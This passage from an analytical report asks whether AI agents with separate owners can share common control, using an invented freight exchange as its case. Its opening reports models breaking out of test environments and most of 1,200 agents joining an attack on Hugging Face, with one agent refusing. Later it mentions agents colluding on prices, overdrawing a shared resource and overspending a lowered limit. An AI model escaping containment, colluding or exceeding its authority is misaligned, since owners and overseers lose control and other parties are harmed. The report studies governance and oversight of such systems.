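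An owner's authority to stop its agents is also of little use until someone notices that they need stopping. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The behaviour first appeared more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, and OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued the wrong aims) as of security. It plans to monitor the models' reasoning more closely and set up a central process for responding to incidents.

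Enslow's criterion lets a component refuse requests as long as it follows the common policies. These agents took action that the policies ruled out, so their conduct was not cooperative autonomy either. They shared something like a unity of purpose, but it was not the purpose OpenAI had given them.

About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack, but they may not all have refused. Some may never have read the relevant messages, and others may have been busy or have reached the end of their run. The investigators describe one agent that did refuse because it judged the activity malicious, though the attack went ahead without it.

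Counting the refusals would require knowing whether each agent had received a call to join and turned it down. The transcripts are an imperfect guide, since noze reports that 7% of those the investigators examined were spoofed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to the week from 7 to 13 July, so it could not establish how many agents had joined in or held back during the preceding two months.

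## Can AI agents with separate owners meet both criteria?

Agents with separate owners can meet both of Enslow's criteria, but only if each owner gives up part of its power over its own agent. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI owned every agent, so it had the authority to stop all of them once it noticed the attack. In the shipment case, nobody has the authority to stop both agents, because the manufacturer can stop only its own agent and the carrier can stop only the other.

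### What ownership adds

A contract cannot cover every situation. The manufacturer and the carrier may agree on a price, a collection day and a penalty for lateness, but not on which language model the carrier's agent uses or whether the carrier may switch the agent off at weekends. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that owning an asset means having the right to decide whatever contracts about it leave open, a right they called residual control.

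Their theory helps explain why a firm sometimes buys a supplier instead of signing a contract with it. The buyer gains the right to decide in unforeseen cases, but the supplier's manager loses that right and has less reason to invest effort in the business. In one of their examples, an insurance salesperson who owns the client list can build it up without fear that the insurer will give the clients to someone else.

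A carrier's residual control over its AI agent consists mainly of the powers to instruct it, reconfigure it, withdraw it from a task and stop it altogether. The carrier has each power unless an agreement restricts it, for instance by obliging the carrier to keep the agent running on weekdays or to announce a change of model a week ahead. The carrier could still break such an agreement, because it keeps the technical means to do so.

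Several firms often share these powers. If the carrier rents its agent, it writes the instructions, a vendor hosts the software and can suspend the account, and a developer can replace the model. Reid and colleagues treat an organisation and its vendor as joint deployers of a single agent. This keeps the classification simple but obscures the fact that the carrier cannot safely promise its agent will behave the same way next month unless the vendor has promised the carrier the same.

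### Authority over the agent's goals

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes a test of autonomy based on whether anyone holds a mandate for the agent, regardless of who owns it. A mandate is a revocable record of what the agent may do on the holder's behalf. The agent is "delegated" if someone holds a mandate and "autonomous" if nobody does, even if someone chose its original goals and can shut it down. A self-driving car is therefore a delegated agent as long as its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

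The test separates two powers that one party usually holds. In Ferreira's terms, the owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down, while the principal holds the mandate and can revoke it. If the carrier rents its agent, the vendor may be the owner in this narrower sense, and the carrier may be the principal, who can end the agent's authority to book loads.

None of the agents in the shipment case is autonomous by this test, since each acts for a firm that can revoke its mandate. This is consistent with Enslow, who asked how components relate to one another. The carrier's agent answers to the carrier but takes no orders from the manufacturer, so it can be a delegated agent in its own firm and an autonomous component in the larger system.

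Ferreira, who works at Wyrde AI, offers a theory and reports no experiments. The distinction is still useful for drafting agreements between firms. Only the holder of the mandate can promise which loads the agent will accept, and only the agent's operator can promise to keep it running.

### Systems of systems

Engineers faced a similar problem before AI agents, when they connected radar networks, satellites and command centres that different organisations ran. Mark Maier, a systems engineer, proposed two distinguishing features of a "system of systems" in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998). Operational independence means that each part could do useful work without the others. Managerial independence means that each part actually runs under its own management and for its own purposes.

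The carrier meets both criteria because it already delivers other firms' goods and could continue to do so if the manufacturer closed. A worker agent that exists only to complete sub-tasks for an orchestrator meets neither.

Maier distinguished directed, collaborative and virtual systems. Judith Dahmann and Kristen Baldwin added the acknowledged type in 2008, after studying US defence projects.

| Type | Who manages the whole | Agreed purpose? | Freight example |
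|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager, whose purpose normally takes priority | Yes | A company with its own factory, trucks and insurance arm |
| Acknowledged | A designated manager with its own resources, while the members keep their own goals and funding | Yes | Independent firms on an exchange with an appointed operator |
| Collaborative | The members together, with no central power to compel them | Yes | Carriers that agree on shared rules among themselves |
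| Virtual | Nobody | No | Firms whose agents find one another on the internet |

Acknowledged and collaborative systems combine common aims with separate owners. The parts of a directed system could also formally have different owners, but in normal operation they work for the central purpose. A virtual system has separate owners and no agreed aim.

Maier's two marks don't determine whether a part may refuse a request. For example, an independently managed carrier may be contractually bound to accept every load a customer offers, while a company may let its own trucking department refuse loads. His system types also don't specify how much the common rules cover. Members of a collaborative system might agree only on a message format, which is too little for unity of control.

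### Three levels of common governance

Reid and colleagues classify systems of AI agents by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. A single outside agent can therefore change the classification of a whole system. For example, a company may build a booking system for human customers and regard it as internal. Once a customer books through an agent, the system includes an agent that the company does not govern.

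At the first level, singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. In the shipment case, the manufacturer would own a fleet of trucks and a captive insurer, a company set up to insure the manufacturer's own risks. Head office writes the rules for all three agents, can read all their logs, and can stop any of them, but it may still let them refuse requests. The fleet's agent could decline a load when every truck is busy, and the insurer's agent could decline to cover more than $50,000 of goods in one truck.

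Head office may miss a breach even if it has access to every log. Reid and colleagues point out that agents can act faster than people can review their actions, and that the record of one task may be spread across several agents' working memory.

In federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, and no single organisation can direct all the agents. The members may write the rules jointly, or a mediating party may set them as a condition of entry. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. Two national regulators and two air traffic control systems handle the flight, but it is routine because both countries work within one international framework.

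Suppose the manufacturer, several independent carriers and several insurers join a freight exchange. Its rulebook gives each agent an hour to answer a request, lists the grounds on which it may refuse, and requires a carrier that accepts to hold its truck while the customer arranges insurance. The manufacturer now wants to ship parts worth $80,000:

1. A carrier's agent has a free truck within 50 kilometres, which the rulebook treats as room for the load, so it accepts and holds the truck.
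2. An insurer's agent declines to cover the load, because its owner insures at most $50,000 per truck. It offers to cover two trucks with $40,000 of parts in each.
3. The manufacturer's agent asks the first carrier for another truck. That carrier has none, so its agent refuses.
4. A second carrier accepts. The insurer confirms cover for both trucks, and the manufacturer's agent confirms the whole arrangement.

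Two agents refused something, and both refusals followed the common rules. If no second truck had been available, the manufacturer's agent would have released the first, and nobody would have had a useless booking.

To detect breaches, each firm can examine its own agent, and the operator of the exchange can monitor what passes between agents. This lets the operator find patterns that no member could. In a pricing example from Reid and colleagues, sellers' agents raise prices together without exchanging messages, and the marketplace detects the matching rises and suspends the agents from trading. The operator can exclude an agent from the exchange, but only the agent's owner can switch it off.

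The third level covers open environments, which have no central authority and no framework common to all agents. The manufacturer's agent finds a carrier in a public directory and an insurer through a web search. Each firm sets rules for its own agent and detects only the breaches that show up in its own dealings. Reid and colleagues advise an owner to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first.

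Exclusion is weak at this level because the manufacturer can block a dishonest carrier only from its own systems. Other manufacturers may go on using the carrier, and it can return under a new name. Reid and colleagues report that researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could trace its more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or nearly 90 agents per person. Ten favourable reviews of a carrier might therefore come from one person, possibly the carrier's owner.

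Owners can still adopt common standards voluntarily, and one step in an encounter between strangers can have firmer rules than the rest. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets a merchant and the banks involved recognise that an agent made a purchase for a cardholder. Such a service helps identify who authorised the freight payment, but it does not determine whether the carrier may cancel on Wednesday night.

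### The shipment and the five criteria

The table applies Enslow's criteria to the three versions of the shipment. Entries with an asterisk are this report's own judgements about the invented case. The others follow directly from the sources' definitions of the criteria and levels.

| Criterion | One owner | Freight exchange | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple resources | Several trucks, but only one insurer* | Yes, if the exchange can move work from one member to another* | Many firms, but nobody can reassign their work* |
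| Component interconnection | Yes, by messages | Yes, by messages | Yes, by messages |
| Unity of control | Yes, if the owner sets common rules and the agents follow them* | Yes, if the rulebook covers refusals and binds the members* | No common framework |
| System transparency | Yes, if agents request a service by name* | Partly, because the firms sometimes need to know who is acting* | No, because each agent has to find and check its counterparties* |
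| Cooperative autonomy | Only if the owner permits refusal* | Yes, within the rulebook* | Agents can refuse freely, but not within a common policy* |

Common ownership makes unity of control easier to achieve, but it does not provide component autonomy. The manufacturer's captive insurer is the only insurer in its system, so if it refuses cover, the parts are left uninsured. The manufacturer could buy cover from another insurer, but if that insurer also used an agent, the system would no longer have one owner.

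The agents are freer to refuse in an open environment than on the exchange, but they do not meet the autonomy criterion there because they have no common policies under which to make decisions.

The exchange is the only version with separate owners that can meet both criteria. Whether it does depends on the contents of its rulebook.

### Why a shared goal is not enough

The manufacturer, the carrier and the insurer all want the parts to arrive undamaged. This gives them some unity of purpose, but it does not settle whether the carrier's agent may abandon the load for a better-paid one, or how quickly the insurer's agent must respond. The firms could answer such questions differently, even with good intentions, and discover the disagreement only when something goes wrong.

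Firms can even damage a resource they all need. Reid and colleagues cite the GovSim experiments, in which groups of language models drew on a shared resource, such as a fishery, that renews itself if nobody takes too much. Given neutral instructions, the models quickly depleted it in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. The simulation does not show how often freight agents would do the same, but the exchange could have a similar problem with loading bays. Each carrier's agent has a reason to reserve a few extra bays in case it needs them, and any it doesn't use stand empty while other trucks wait.

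If only one carrier held back, it would not help much, since the others would take the bays it left free. A limit of three unconfirmed reservations per carrier would solve the problem, but only if it applied to all of them. The carriers' common interest gives them a reason to agree on such a rule, but they still have to write and enforce it.

### When an owner changes the rules or leaves

An owner on the exchange keeps its own rules alongside the common ones. As before, let A(r, s) be the set of responses that the common policy permits to request r in local state s. Let Bᵢ(r, s) be the set that owner i permits its own agent. The agent can obey both only by choosing from the responses in both sets,

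A(r, s) ∩ Bᵢ(r, s).

Suppose the rulebook requires a carrier with a free truck to take standard loads at $550. Then A contains only "accept". If the carrier tells its agent to take nothing under $600, Bᵢ contains only "refuse". The sets don't overlap, so the agent has to break one of the rules. The carrier may have meant no harm and simply changed its minimum price.

*Governing Governance* (King, 2016), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, develops a formal method for finding such conflicts. It was part of a project to collect environmental data from sensors, such as weather radars and phone cameras, that belonged to different owners. Owners would probably join only if the contract suited their own policies, so King proposes a thin upper layer of rules that guides how the owners write their detailed rules. The European Union does something similar when it issues a directive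 and lets each member state choose how to comply.

King's software checks whether a lower rule can conflict with a higher one and looks for the smallest change that would remove the conflict. An exchange could run such a check before a carrier's new minimum took effect. The owner would still write its agent's rules, but only within limits it had accepted. King applied the method to legal case studies and a simulated sensor system, not to agents built on language models. Such agents may depart from their written rules, for example by misreading them, and the check would not detect this.

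An owner's change to an agent's authority can also take effect too late. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent whose owner lowers its spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller has no way of knowing that the limit changed and may already have shipped the goods. The agent should have checked its authority again just before committing, and a cooling-off period would have given the buyer a chance to correct the error.

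The rulebook can specify when a change applies. King also formalises rules about how rules may change, and gives the example of the US Constitution's ban on retroactive laws. By analogy, the exchange could let a carrier raise its minimum price at any time, but only for new requests.

Leaving needs a similar rule. If a carrier can quit at any moment and abandon the loads it has accepted, the common policy binds it only as long as it wishes to comply. If it has to give 30 days' notice and deliver those loads, the other firms can plan on that basis.

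Stopping an agent is a special case, because a carrier must be able to switch off an agent that is making dangerous mistakes. The rulebook should not take this power away, but it can make the carrier responsible for the agent's remaining duties under the agreement. The carrier's staff would then have to deliver the accepted loads or find another firm to do so.

### Who is responsible if nobody knows who acted?

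Under system transparency, the manufacturer's agent would ask the exchange for a truck without needing to know which carrier sent it. If the parts arrived wet, the manufacturer would want compensation, and the insurer would want to know which firm's mistake it was paying for. A company that owned all the agents would also look for the cause, but it would bear the loss whatever it found.

Much of this conflict disappears if the exchange hides the carrier's identity only at the time of the request. Enslow's criterion concerns what users need to know to obtain a service, and it does not forbid a record of who provided it. It also lets users ask for a particular server, although Enslow and Saponas allow this for performance rather than liability reasons.

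Reid and colleagues list what such a record needs when it spans several firms. Each agent needs an identity that others can trace to a responsible firm, any tampering with the log has to be detectable, and each firm has to sign the entries for its own agents. A signature prevents a firm from later claiming that it recorded something else, but it does not prove that the entry is true. For example, the carrier could still falsely record that it covered the parts with a tarpaulin at 9:15.

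Even an accurate record may not identify anyone at fault. Reid and colleagues warn that two firms can attach different meanings to the same field in a message. If the manufacturer's agent enters Friday noon as the "deadline", meaning arrival, and the carrier's agent takes it to mean collection, the parts will arrive late even though each agent followed its own definition. The rulebook therefore has to define such terms and specify how to divide losses that no single firm caused.

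A firm sometimes needs information about a carrier before it agrees. An insurer may charge more for a carrier with many accidents, and a manufacturer may refuse to use a carrier that once lost its goods. The exchange can reveal the carrier's name before the firms confirm, though this reduces transparency somewhat. It can also let the carrier prove a particular fact, such as that it holds a valid licence, without disclosing anything else.

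A third option is for the operator to take responsibility towards the manufacturer and recover any loss from the carrier. The manufacturer then needs to know only the operator, so this option preserves the most transparency. But the operator takes on the risk that a carrier cannot pay, and it will presumably charge for that.

### Are agreed rules just a contract?

One could object that the rulebook is only a contract. Two firms sign a contract because neither can command the other, so a contract looks like evidence that control is missing.

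For Enslow and Saponas, however, control consists of common policies, and their autonomy criterion rules out a master that commands the other components. A system that met the objector's standard of control would therefore fail Enslow's definition. A contract can set out common policies as well as a company's internal manual can.

The objection does succeed against weak agreements. Firms that may ignore their common rules at will have built an ordinary computer network. A manufacturer and a carrier that share only the standard load tender are not under common control either, because the tender includes no criteria for accepting or refusing a load.

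The rulebook is also limited in scope. It covers only the trucks that carriers offer through the exchange, while Enslow's policies must cover all the resources in the system. The system under common control therefore consists of those trucks, not the whole firms. This boundary is acceptable if trucks stay inside it for a reasonable time. If a carrier can withdraw a truck a minute before a request arrives, it can avoid the rule that it must accept loads when it has room.

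Separate owners also need a reason to follow the common policies. King distinguishes forcing agents to behave a certain way from regulating them with rules and penalties, which leaves the choice to them. If a carrier can gain $300 by dropping an accepted load and the exchange detects 60% of such breaches, a penalty of $500 exactly offsets the expected gain (0.6 × $500 = $300). The carrier's agent can still drop the load, but its owner has no financial reason to want it to. In an open environment, where the only penalty may be exclusion and a new identity may cost $20, the same carrier would lose little by dropping the load.

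The law has long imposed rules of this kind on separate owners. Under the traditional common law of England and the United States, a common carrier had to accept goods from anyone who offered reasonable payment, unless it had no room or did not carry goods of that type. Each carrier owned its wagons and judged for itself whether they were full, but it could not refuse a customer just because it preferred another.

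### When the answer is yes

Agents with separate owners can meet both criteria if their owners accept an agreement that does the following:

- It states how agents accept, negotiate and refuse a defined class of requests, and which resources it covers.
- It leaves each agent a real choice in some cases, such as whether to take a load below the standard price.
- It limits how owners may change their own agents' rules, and requires notice and the completion of accepted work before they leave.
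- It gives someone other than the accused firm the means to detect a breach, and makes breaches cost more than they bring in.
- It lets the members establish afterwards which firm's agent acted.

The first two conditions come fairly directly from Enslow's definition. The other three deal with problems that separate ownership creates.

An exchange that fined carriers for every refusal would have unity of control but hardly any component autonomy. The carriers' agents would resemble servers in a cluster with one scheduler, even though each agent had a different owner. Conversely, if a group of firms agreed to help one another "where possible" and let each firm decide what that means, their agents would be free to refuse, but the agreement would contain no common criteria. The 13 banks in the Swift trial could meet both criteria only when exchanging fraud patterns, and only if their terms specify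 when a bank may withhold a pattern.

The freight exchange is a possible design whose parts exist mostly in separate places. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within limits that Walmart sets, but Reid and colleagues report that people still represent the suppliers. They also find that vendors' identity systems may not work together, and that no institution has taken charge of connecting them. Until one does, an exchange would have to issue its own identities and admit only firms it had checked.
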